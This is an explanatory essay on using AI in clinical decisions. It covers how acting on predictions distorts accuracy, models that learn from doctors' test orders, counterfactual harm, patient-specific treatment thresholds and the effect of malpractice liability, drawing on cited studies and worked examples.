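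A useful model can look less accurate once doctors act on it. Suppose half of a clinic's untreated patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other half have a 10% risk. A model identifies the high-risk half, and doctors give them a drug that cuts their risk to 15%. Among 1,000 patients, this prevents 75 heart attacks, but the model's area under the ROC curve falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A clinic that monitored only this score might withdraw the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model that stays calibrated after doctors start using it has either changed no one's treatment or changed treatment only for patients whose outcomes the change doesn't affect.

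The researchers leave more complicated settings to later work, such as hospitals that already varied treatment from patient to patient. In their simulations, though, some models were harmful even without extreme treatment effects, and some of these gained more than 0.1 in area under the curve. The American and European regulatory guidance they reviewed on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which would not reveal the harm.

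It is hard to say how often this happens in hospitals, because nobody sees what would have happened to patients whose treatment was withheld. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), 38 experts reviewed the cases of 1,431 patients who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. The experts judged that 913 of them (64%) would have had some chance of recovery if life support had continued, though that chance may often have been small. A model trained on these patients would predict that similar patients will die, and doctors could then cite that prediction as a reason to withdraw life support.

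Such a policy can also remain in place after the facts that justified it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. If the rule excludes stem-cell transplant recipients and the machines then improve, the hospital will have no new cases showing that ECMO could now save these patients.

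### Predictions that repeat the doctor's suspicion

An AI can also predict well because doctors have already noticed something is wrong. When doctors worry about a patient, they order extra blood tests, measure things more often and call in specialists, and the record includes all of this. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that training to reduce prediction error does not distinguish signs of a doctor's suspicion from signs of the illness itself.

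The traces can be very informative. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and records of what staff did. Without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, these models came close to the published performance of models that used full health records.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An early version had an area under the ROC curve of 0.62 when researchers counted all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they left out predictions made after the first evidence that doctors were planning treatment, it fell to 0.47, no better than chance. This also changed the mix of patients, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much the model's accuracy depended on signs of what doctors were already planning.

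An updated version did much better: its scores fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when researchers stopped counting at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. So a sepsis model need not depend heavily on such orders, although a doctor may be worried for some time before ordering anything.

Developers' usual checks for data leakage don't catch this problem. Leakage is the use of information that would not have been available when the prediction was made, such as a discharge code. A test order is already in the record when the model runs, so the checks don't flag it.

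Proper scoring rules don't help either, since they reward any input that improves the forecast. Yang and colleagues prove that if test orders contain no information about the disease beyond the doctor's own assessment and the rest of the record, the model's output adds none either. In the notation of information theory,

I(W; S | V, B) = 0

where W is whether the patient has the disease, S is the model's output, V is the rest of the record and B is the doctor's assessment. The model can still improve on a forecast based on V alone, which is the comparison a developer normally makes.

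Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at one o'clock and orders a lactate test. The order causes the model to raise an alert at two, and the diagnosis enters the record at six. The developer can report a four-hour warning, but the alert came an hour after the doctor suspected sepsis. Yang and colleagues use a similar example to show that a model could predict sepsis perfectly and still always alert too late to give the doctor new information.

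Such an alert may help inform colleagues, but it can also mislead. The AI might raise its estimate of the clot risk for the woman with chest pain from 6% to 12% because her doctor requested a scan. A doctor who takes this as a second opinion would be counting the same suspicion twice, and with a treatment threshold of 10%, that would be enough to change the decision. The model would also work worst in hospitals where staff are slow to recognise sepsis, the ones that most need a warning.

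### Deaths caused and deaths not prevented

Even someone who knew exactly how a treatment changes the death rate might not know enough to choose. The losses used so far depend on what the doctor does and on what is true of the patient or happens afterwards. Some people also care about what would have happened under the other choice. They think it is worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died.

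Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, interpret "first, do no harm" by dividing patients according to what would happen to them with and without treatment.

| | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive treated | Treatment makes no difference | Treatment saves the patient |
| Would die treated | Treatment kills the patient | Treatment makes no difference |

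If treatment saves a share s of patients and kills a share k, and a death caused is w times as bad as a death not prevented, the gain from treating everyone is

s − w × k

When w is 1, this is the difference in survival between treated and untreated patients, which a randomised trial can estimate. When w is greater than 1, we need to know s and k separately.

In a hypothetical trial, 60% of patients survive with a drug and 50% survive without it. The drug may save 10 patients in every 100 and kill none, but the results would be the same if it saved 50 and killed 40. If a death the drug causes counts twice as much as a death it prevents, the net gain is 10 in the first case and −30 in the second, and the drug is worth giving only if it kills fewer than 10 in 100. A larger trial wouldn't show how many patients the drug kills, because no patient can both take it and not take it. Medical knowledge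 can sometimes help identify those deaths, as when a patient on an anticoagulant dies of a bleed, though that patient might otherwise have died of a clot.

Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out which losses of this kind can be used to rank treatment policies from data. They assume that the data come from a trial, or from records that include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Without further assumptions about the patients, the ranking is possible only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome under each option, plus any amount that doesn't depend on the decision. A loss with w greater than 1 isn't additive, because it gives special weight to the combination of surviving if untreated and dying if treated.

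With only two options, an additive loss always ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss that ignores what would have happened under the other option. With three or more, an additive loss can produce rankings that no ordinary loss can. For example, a doctor choosing between waiting, tablets and surgery might count an extra loss for operating on someone who would have recovered with tablets. A trial can estimate how many patients recover with tablets, so it can also estimate this loss.

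Koch and Imai note an exception for treatments that never harm anyone. For these treatments, k is zero, and the data can rank policies under any value of w. The exception doesn't apply to anticoagulants, because they can cause fatal bleeds.

When the data can't rank the policies, Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the smallest worst-case loss compared with a reference policy, such as treating nobody. They tried this on right heart catheterisation, a test in which doctors pass a tube into the heart. The recommendations varied substantially with the reference policy and with how much extra weight the researchers gave to deaths caused by the test.

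Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, reject the idea that "do no harm" has to rule out any treatment that may kill a patient whom another treatment would have saved. If two treatments do equally well in trials, they argue, a doctor may properly give either, even though the two may save different patients. They propose that a doctor does harm by choosing a treatment with a worse expected outcome, given what is known about the patient, and a trial can detect harm of this kind.

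Their definition fits medical practice better, and the treatment threshold is based on it. But it won't satisfy a patient who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and an AI couldn't learn from any amount of outcome data which treatments that patient should accept. The debate continues in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026), which proposes maximising the benefit to the population while keeping harm, relative to an existing policy, below an acceptable level.

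### What trials and causal estimates require

For ordinary losses, researchers can estimate each patient's outcome separately for each treatment, which is much better than predicting outcomes under past care. In the radiotherapy example, a model that estimated a 40% chance of survival with treatment and 20% without it for patients with fast-growing tumours would have led the hospital to the right decision.

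Separate forecasts for each action also remain true when people act on them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of predicting Covid-19 cases. If a forecast of many cases leads people to distance and prevents those cases, and a forecast of few cases leads them not to distance and many are infected, no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can correctly predict few cases with distancing and many without it.

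The data are hard to get. Randomised trials are the most reliable source, but van Geloven and colleagues point out that they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. A trial large enough to show that a drug works on average may be far too small to show which patients it works best for.

Ordinary health records cover far more people, but researchers have to adjust for every important reason why some patients received the treatment and others didn't. That requires data on those reasons, which may change over time, and on when each patient started and stopped treatment. If a doctor withheld a drug because a patient looked frail and never wrote that down, the drug may look more effective than it is because the people who took it were healthier to begin with. Using a larger dataset or a more powerful model would not correct this error.

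*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applied these methods to the records of 4 million people in Britain to estimate their risk with and without preventive treatment. For blood pressure drugs, an existing method gave inconsistent estimates from one visit to the next. A new method fixed this and was no worse at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients. However, the framework assumes researchers already know which factors cause which.

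Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test of whether a model helps patients. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or hospitals get the model, then compare the outcomes of all their patients. In the radiotherapy example, a large enough trial would have shown 10 extra deaths per 100 patients at the hospitals that used the model, despite its higher accuracy there.

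## Patients' preferences

A doctor could know exactly how each treatment would change a patient's chances and still recommend the wrong one, because patients value the same results differently. A decision is preference-sensitive when the choice between medically reasonable options depends on what the patient values.

A man whose prostate cancer hasn't spread can often choose between surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring, in which doctors treat the cancer only if it grows. Surgery can cause impotence and incontinence, and radiotherapy can damage the bowel. Monitoring avoids or delays these harms, but the cancer may spread in the meantime.

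Suppose, using invented figures, that surgery lowers the chance of a cancer spreading over 15 years from 9% to 5% but makes an extra 30 men in every 100 impotent. For every 100 men treated, four fewer cancers spread, so surgery is the better choice for a man who thinks spread is more than 7.5 times as bad as impotence. If one man puts the ratio at 20 and another puts it at 3, they should choose differently, even if their tumours and their chances are identical. An AI that diagnosed both men perfectly would still need their preferences to recommend the right treatment for each.

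### The right disease and the wrong treatment

*Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) uses "preference diagnosis" to mean a doctor's estimate of what a patient would choose if fully informed. A doctor who identifies the disease correctly but gets this estimate wrong has made a "preference misdiagnosis."

The paper illustrates the idea with two women. Linda, 58, never had cancer but has breast surgery because the hospital mixed up her biopsy results. Susan, 78, has heart failure and breast cancer, and her surgeon insists on removing the breast. Afterwards she talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy to slow her own cancer, expecting to die of something else first. Susan realises she would have done the same. The hospital investigates Linda's case, but nobody notices that anything went wrong in Susan's.

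A count of right answers would record an error for Linda and a success for Susan. Susan may also have been overdiagnosed, but a preference misdiagnosis doesn't require that. Even if her cancer had been certain to cause symptoms, she might have preferred a shorter life without the operation.

The comparison with medical diagnosis is imperfect because a pathologist can check whether Linda had cancer, but nobody can observe what a fully informed patient would choose, since hardly any patient is fully informed. Researchers instead compare what doctors believe about patients with what patients report, or check whether patients choose differently after learning more.

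### How well doctors guess

Mulley and colleagues' most striking figures are about breast cancer and come from *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010), which set out to find good questions for a questionnaire. Doctors believed that 71% of patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. They also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, compared with 59% who did. These figures suggest that doctors were wrong about patients in general, but they don't show how often a doctor misread a particular patient.

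In *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis*, doctors guessed whether each of 518 patients wanted to know their risk of dying within a year. The doctors were right for 55% of them. Their agreement with the patients scored 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Graus, Broekman and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, studied a harder choice, faced by patients at 10 Dutch hospitals whose pancreatic cancer had spread. Most could choose either of two kinds of chemotherapy or supportive care, which relieves symptoms without attacking the cancer. The patients received a one-page summary of the options and could use an online guide at home.

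Of the 59 patients who then stated a preference, 22 (37%) wanted something different from what their oncologist had preferred after the first consultation. Oncologists disagreed with 2 of the 27 patients who chose the more intensive chemotherapy, but with 9 of the 10 who chose supportive care. Beforehand, only 3% of clinicians expected patients to depart from the clinicians' preference more often.

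The disagreement over supportive care is probably overstated. The oncologists gave their views before the patients had time to reflect, and some may have assumed that the patient wanted active treatment. Doctors were also unlikely to offer the guide to people for whom supportive care was clearly best. Still, only 44% of the patients who wanted supportive care eventually chose it.

Other studies measure how information changes patients' choices. Mulley and colleagues report the share of patients who preferred surgery. For angina, they count patients who preferred either bypass surgery or a procedure to open the artery.

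| Condition | Before or without extra information | With extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal bleeding from the uterus | 48% | 38% |
| Stable angina (chest pain from narrowed arteries) | 75% | 58% |
| Herniated disc | 47% | 32% |
| Spinal stenosis (narrowing of the spinal canal) | 29% | 39% |

The evidence from the two back conditions is the most persuasive, because patients' choices moved in opposite directions. A herniated disc usually gets better without surgery and spinal stenosis usually doesn't, so patients seem to have responded to the facts. The evidence is weaker for benign enlargement of the prostate. In an observational study, 40% fewer men wanted surgery once they understood the risk of sexual problems. One small randomised trial found a similar fall and another found a rise, but neither result was statistically significant.

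Not all of these changes mean that doctors had misread patients' values. Mulley and colleagues note that 88% of angina patients wrongly believed that opening the artery would reduce their risk of a heart attack. Correcting that belief may change a patient's choice without changing their values.

Relatives are not a reliable substitute for asking the patient. In the studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews, the people who would decide on a patient's behalf typically predicted the patient's wishes correctly about 71% of the time. Their mistakes may also tend towards more treatment than the patient wants. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* found that when patients and families disagreed about pursuing treatment, the family favoured it in 88.5% of cases.

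Doctors could ask patients what they prefer, but often they don't. Lee and colleagues (2014) surveyed breast cancer patients about chemotherapy, and most said nobody had asked for their preference. The patients' goals had no measurable association with the treatment they received.

### From a patient's answers to a threshold

Asking patients what they prefer is most useful if their answers can be combined with the probability of each outcome. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main ways of measuring utilities, which are numbers for how much a patient values each outcome. The simplest is to have patients rate each outcome on a scale from death to perfect health, but a rating doesn't show what risks they would take to avoid that outcome.

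The standard gamble measures how much utility a patient assigns to a health condition. The patient chooses between living with the condition for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of full health and 1 − p of death. The interviewer varies p until the patient has no preference between the two. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the gamble has an expected utility of p, so the condition must also have a utility of p.

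The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. Someone who has no preference between 30 years with a condition and 27 years in full health gives the condition a utility of 27/30, or 0.9.

Either answer can set a treatment threshold for the woman with chest pain. To keep the sums simple, suppose she must choose between taking the anticoagulant for three months and going without it. On the figures given earlier, roughly 5% of untreated clots are fatal. The drug causes a fatal bleed in 0.2% of patients and a nonfatal major bleed in 1.4%. Suppose also that the drug prevents every death from a clot, and that everyone who survives a major bleed has lasting weakness.

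Let x be the utility she would lose by living with that weakness. The harm of a needless anticoagulant is then

H = 0.002 + 0.014x

A patient with a clot runs the same risk of bleeding but avoids the 5% risk of death, so B = 0.05 − H. The treatment threshold, H / (H + B), is therefore

t = (0.002 + 0.014x) / 0.05

Suppose that in the standard gamble she would accept at most a 4% risk of death to avoid the weakness. Then x is 0.04 and her threshold is 5.1%, so with a 6% chance of a clot she should take the drug. Suppose that in the time trade-off she would give up 3 of her remaining 30 years to avoid it. Then x is 0.1 and her threshold is 6.8%, so with the same chance of a clot she should wait.

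She could have answered both questions honestly. Someone who dreads any gamble with death will accept only a small risk of it to be rid of the weakness, which makes the weakness look mild. It looks worse if the question is how many years of life she would give up instead, and she cares little about her last few. Neither attitude has much to do with the weakness itself, but here the treatment depends on the choice of method.

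In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, such as the risk of a clot, the risk of a bleed and the number of clinic visits. They don't have to name a probability or a number of years. Researchers then calculate the weights that best explain the choices. If people would accept 12 extra non-fatal bleeds to prevent one death, a bleed counts for a twelfth of a death, and the threshold is 6.3%. But these weights are normally averages over many people, and Yu and colleagues point out that applying a group's utilities to an individual can override that person's own.

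### How the questions shape the answers

Yu and colleagues warn that people's answers depend on how the question is worded. A 4% risk of death and a 96% chance of survival are the same thing, but the first may sound worse. A hospital that always used the first wording could end up with different thresholds from one that always used the second, even if the two hospitals' patients had the same values.

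Adaptation to illness is a harder problem. People who live with a disability often rate their lives more highly than healthy people expect, and the woman has never had the weakness she is rating. She might put x at 0.1 tonight but at 0.02 after living with it for a year, which would lower her threshold from 6.8% to 4.6%. Her later answer would draw on experience but might also reflect lowered expectations, and she has to decide now.

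*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), an article by Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, argues that data on preferences must come from people who are ill, and that answers to hypothetical questions are of doubtful value. It adds that a serious diagnosis is likely to change what a patient cares about. A profile that a patient filled in while healthy could therefore mislead a doctor once the patient is seriously ill.

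Some patients may also have no settled preference until someone asks. Few people have considered how many years of life they would trade for a stronger arm, so they may form a view during the interview, influenced by the examples and the order of the questions. Graus and colleagues couldn't tell whether their patients had changed their minds while using the guide or had held the same view all along. If a preference forms during the interview, there is no earlier one to check the answer against. An AI that learned to predict such answers might learn the effects of the questionnaire.

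These problems matter most for patients near the threshold. In the example, the woman's threshold would be 4% if she didn't mind the weakness at all and 32% if she thought it as bad as death. If her chance of a clot were 1% or 50%, her answer wouldn't affect the decision.

### A threshold for each patient

The ethicist Kathleen Creel and her colleagues argue that the thresholds in diagnostic AI should depend on each patient's values. Under their proposal, as Stanford HAI describes it, patients would fill in a short survey before a scan. It might ask whether they would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour than miss a cancer. The AI would report the probability of disease, and the doctor would use the patient's answers to decide whether that probability was high enough to justify follow-up.

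Creel and colleagues reject the usual fixed threshold, which ignores what the patient wants. They also reject having the AI adjust the threshold to the patient's values and make the recommendation without using the doctor's judgement. Patient groups they consulted at Stanford and Washington University disliked leaving the doctor out too.

Their case against the fixed threshold is stronger than their case for keeping the doctor involved. A doctor can notice that a patient misunderstood a question, or remember that the patient had a bleeding ulcer last month. But a doctor can also misread the patient, as oncologists seem to do with people who want less treatment.

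The survey would have to produce a number, which is difficult. Someone who agrees that missing a cancer is worse than needless surgery might think it twice as bad or 200 times as bad. Stanford HAI suggests a threshold of 90% or higher for a patient who is averse to treatment. That threshold implies that a false alarm is at least nine times as bad as a missed cancer, which few people believe if the follow-up is only a biopsy.

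Time is another obstacle. The Dutch patients who used the online guide typically spent 50 minutes on it per session, and most paused before deciding, typically for four days. The woman in the emergency department doesn't have that much time. A short survey in advance would be quicker, but it would rely on answers to hypothetical questions. Doctors could save time by asking only patients whose answers might change the decision, which raises the question of when an AI should ask.

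Personal thresholds may also seem unfair. Two women with identical mammograms could get different advice because they filled in a form differently. If people who distrust hospitals tend to say they want fewer tests, their cancers will be found later, and the software will appear to have followed their wishes. When scans are scarce, a patient who exaggerates how much she fears a missed cancer could move ahead of one who answers honestly.

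A fixed threshold is also unfair, because it applies one judgment of how much each of the two errors matters to every patient. A hospital could reduce the risks of personal thresholds by checking which groups choose high ones and whether they understood the questions. It could also allocate scarce scans by expected health benefit, and use personal thresholds only to let patients decline a scan.

Patients may also regret their decisions. Suppose that 1,000 women say they want a biopsy only if their chance of cancer is above 5%, and each has a 4% chance. None has a biopsy, and 40 have cancer. Many of the 40 will wish they had answered differently, and some may blame the hospital for having asked. Their decision could still have been right, given what they knew and wanted. Patients can also regret treatment they did have, as Susan's case shows, although that regret is easier to overlook. A patient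 who expects to feel much worse about a missed cancer than about a needless biopsy can reasonably count that feeling as part of the loss, which lowers her threshold for a biopsy.

### How many mistakes people will accept from an AI

According to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), developers largely set the performance targets for medical AI themselves, and often nobody knows whether they considered users' preferences. For this study, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues sent questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public in Sweden.

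In one scenario, a nurse decides which people with chest pain need urgent care. The nurse correctly refers 84 of every 100 patients with an emergency and needlessly refers 66 of every 100 without one. Physicians wanted an AI to refer at least 95 of the 100 emergencies, and the public wanted it to refer all 100. Both groups wanted no more than 50 needless referrals. The answers followed a similar pattern for sore throats and for detecting heart attacks on heart tracings.

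We can't tell from these answers how many needless referrals respondents would accept to prevent one missed emergency, because they set a separate limit for each kind of error. Taken literally, a demand for no missed cases means accepting any number of false alarms, yet the same people wanted fewer of those too. Arvidsson notes on the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* page that an AI could easily avoid missing any serious disease by calling everyone sick, but it would then be useless.

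People may demand this much of doctors as well as machines. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a survey of Dutch family doctors, found that most would accept missing between 0.1% and 1% of cases of acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Doctors actually miss an estimated 0.5% to 5%. So doctors hold themselves to a standard that they probably don't meet.

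The Swedish response rates were 45% for physicians and 31% for the public, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. A Danish survey by Ploug and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between AI systems and found that they cared about more than performance. The three most important factors were that physicians remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment, that the AI can explain its advice, and that it has been tested for discrimination.

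### When the AI and the radiologist disagree

In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) randomly assigned 1,606 American adults to groups and asked them to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. Some learned that a radiologist, with or without an AI that agreed, put their risk of cancer at 1–2% and advised another scan in six months. Others learned that the radiologist and the AI disagreed, and that either the AI or the radiologist put the risk at 5–15% and advised more tests at once.

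| | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Chose immediate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone, low risk | 4.57 | 37% |
| Radiologist and AI agree, low risk | 4.55 | 37% |
| Only the radiologist advises more tests | 4.63 | 64% |
| Only the AI advises more tests | 4.01 | 52% |

People agreed less with a radiologist who advised fewer tests than the AI did, and were less likely to recommend that radiologist to family and friends. Madanay and colleagues suggest that patients may trust the AI over the doctor when it finds something more serious. But people may simply have taken any warning seriously, and a doctor's warning more seriously than a machine's. This simpler explanation fits the tests they chose. In both kinds of disagreement, people saw one low estimate and one higher one, and more of them chose immediate tests when the higher one came from the radiologist.

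The researchers also asked whether people generally prefer to do everything possible or only what is necessary. They classed 650 as maximisers, 302 as minimisers and the rest as neutral. When only the radiologist advised more tests, maximisers agreed with the radiologist much more than neutral people did and minimisers agreed less, so the two reactions largely cancelled out in the average. When only the AI advised more tests, maximisers objected to the radiologist not advising them, but minimisers were not significantly more supportive of the radiologist than neutral people were.

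A radiologist who overrules the AI's warning loses approval from maximisers and gains little from minimisers, which gives radiologists a reason to order more tests than a patient needs. The participants were only imagining a scan, though, and most would not normally be screened for lung cancer. They also didn't know how accurate the AI or the radiologist was, which a sensible patient would want to know before choosing between them.

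### One boy and five points of view

So far, only one patient's preferences have counted. Yu and colleagues describe a case with several interested parties, in which a healthy 14-year-old boy who is shorter than about 90% of boys his age might take growth hormone.

Even the diagnosis is debatable. In a test that stimulates the body to release the hormone, his level peaks at 8. A normal result is above 10 in the United States but above 7 in many other countries, so the reference label could depend on where he lives. Yu and colleagues think at least as much of the controversy comes from how people weigh the risks and benefits. The doctor might worry about rare side effects from two years of daily injections that may do little. The boy might think even a chance of an extra 2 cm is worth it. His parents, the insurer and the drug company may each see it differently.

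Suppose they all agree that the injections have a 30% chance of adding 2 cm and otherwise do nothing. Each person's treatment threshold is now the lowest chance of success at which they would go ahead. It depends on the ratio of the net benefit they see in success to the harm they see in a failed course. The ratios are invented.

| | Benefit of success ÷ harm of failure | Threshold | Decision at 30% |
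|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | 9 | 10% | Treat |
| Parents | 3 | 25% | Treat |
| Doctor | 1 | 50% | Don't treat |
| Insurer | 0.25 | 80% | Don't treat |

The drug company is paid whether or not the boy grows, so if it cared only about sales, its threshold would be zero.

Averaging the four views in the table doesn't settle whether the boy should have the injections. The average ratio is 3.3, which gives a threshold of 23%, so he should. But the average of the four thresholds is 41%, so he shouldn't. Someone would also have to decide whether the insurer's view should count as much as the boy's, and they couldn't do so by measuring utilities.

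An AI that recommends for or against the injections therefore has to favour someone's values, even if it has the facts right. Yu and colleagues instructed GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to consider the same case from the perspectives of the doctor, the insurer and the parents. A user who sees only the advice may not know whose perspective it reflects. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal by Goldberg and colleagues (2026) to test medical AI on cases where values conflict, and to publish how closely its choices match those of patients, clinicians and insurers. The family could learn from such a label that a program's choices usually match those of insurers. But a program whose choices usually match those of patients could still give this boy the wrong advice, because he may not want what most patients want.

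## Liability and the interests of doctors, hospitals and insurers

Doctors, hospitals and insurers have their own interests in how a patient is treated. A missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit, while a needless scan rarely does and often earns a fee. So even a doctor who knows what a patient wants may have reasons to recommend something else.

### How a lawsuit lowers a doctor's threshold

Suppose a woman has a breast lump and thinks a missed cancer would be 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy. She would want a biopsy only if her chance of cancer were above 1/20, or 5%. Her doctor gives her losses the same weight as she does, but would also find a lawsuit as bad as 80 needless biopsies. If a quarter of missed cancers lead to a lawsuit, a missed cancer is on average 19 + 80/4 = 39 times as bad as a needless biopsy for the doctor, so the doctor's threshold is 1/40, or 2.5%. If the woman's chance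 of cancer is 4%, the doctor will recommend a biopsy that she would refuse if she had the same information.

A fee lowers the threshold further. Let H and B be the harm and benefit of the biopsy to the patient, as before. Let L be the doctor's expected loss from lawsuits when a cancer goes unfound, and F the value of the fee to the doctor. The doctor's threshold is

t = (H − F) / (H + B + L)

With H = 1, B = 19, L = 20 and a fee worth half a needless biopsy, the threshold is 0.5/40, or 1.25%.

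Fear of a lawsuit can also raise a doctor's threshold for treating when the treatment causes obvious injuries. If a patient on an anticoagulant has a major bleed, everyone knows the drug probably caused it. Overdiagnosed patients, by contrast, hardly ever sue, because most of them believe the treatment saved their lives.

### How common is defensive medicine?

Defensive medicine is care that doctors give or avoid mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. Of these, 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Many ordered tests they considered unnecessary, and 42% had recently restricted their practice, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with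 complicated problems.

These answers probably overstate the problem, since doctors who want changes in the law have a reason to blame lawsuits. Studies of what doctors did under different liability rules are more reliable.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, compared the treatment of elderly heart patients in American states with and without reforms limiting malpractice claims. Reforms that directly reduced doctors' potential liability lowered hospital spending by 5–9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

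Active-duty members of the American armed forces could not sue over negligent care at military hospitals, but they could sue over negligent care at civilian ones. In *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied what happened when some base hospitals closed and patients had to move to civilian care. They estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, though they call the evidence suggestive.

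Farmer, Moghtaderi and colleagues (2018) studied how doctors test for coronary artery disease in *Association of Medical Liability Reform With Clinician Approach to Coronary Artery Disease Management*. After some states capped malpractice damages, doctors there became 24% less likely to start with angiography, an invasive X-ray of the heart's arteries, compared with doctors in other states. They used more stress tests, which are safer but less conclusive, and so seem to have become more willing to accept some uncertainty.

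Emergency doctors, however, hardly changed their behaviour when three states made them liable only for gross negligence. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) found no fall in CT or MRI scans in any of the three states, and a small fall in charges in only one. The doctors may not have trusted the new laws to protect them, or they may have feared missing a serious disease whether or not anyone sued.

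Liability seems to have a modest effect on spending. The 5% figure doesn't show how far doctors' thresholds have moved, because it also depends on how many patients are close to the threshold.

### When a doctor follows or overrides an AI

Under American malpractice law, a doctor is generally liable for an injury only if it resulted from care below the professional standard, which is roughly the care a competent doctor in the same specialty would have given. Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this rule to doctors who receive advice from an AI in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

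| The AI recommends | The AI is | If the doctor follows it | If the doctor overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | No injury | Injury, probably liable |
| Standard care | Wrong | Injury, probably not liable | No injury |
| Unusual care | Right | No injury | Injury, probably not liable |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Injury, probably liable | No injury |

The doctor is liable in only two of the eight cases. In both, the doctor departed from standard care and the patient was injured, and the AI's advice makes no difference to liability. Price and colleagues conclude that the legally safest way to use an AI is to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway.

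This removes much of the benefit of a better AI. Suppose an AI recommends unusual care for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who always follows it injures 20 patients and may be liable for every one, while a doctor who always overrides it injures 80 and is probably liable for none. The incentive would change if using such an AI became part of standard care, a possibility the paper also raises.

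### What mock jurors think

Jurors may not reason as Price and colleagues expect. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit. Participants apparently took agreement with the AI as a sign that the doctor had acted reasonably, so following unusual advice may be less risky than the table suggests.

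In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to consider a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They tested whether an AI's warning affected how many people sided with the patient. The table gives the share who did.

| | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
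|---|---|---|
| Radiologist worked without AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality considerably more harshly if an AI had flagged it, but an AI that had also missed it gave the radiologist no clear protection. In the brain-bleed case, participants were much less inclined to blame the radiologist if they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. A hospital could therefore protect its radiologists somewhat by keeping a record of the AI's error rates.

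The change in jurors' views would have only a small direct effect on the biopsy threshold. If the doctor's expected loss from lawsuits rose in proportion to the brain-bleed figures, from 20 to 26, the threshold would fall from 2.5% to 2.2%. But a written warning may also make patients more likely to sue, which the experiment didn't measure. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. Most claims never reach a jury, although lawyers settle them with a jury's likely verdict in mind.

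Doctors who follow an AI to protect themselves will also follow it when it is wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to check an AI's answers. Those who could consult accurate AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received errors in three of their six cases scored 73.3%. In an American study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI predictions lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on hardly helped. This is a problem for any law that relies on doctors to catch an AI's mistakes, because they often fail to do so.

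### The law in 2026

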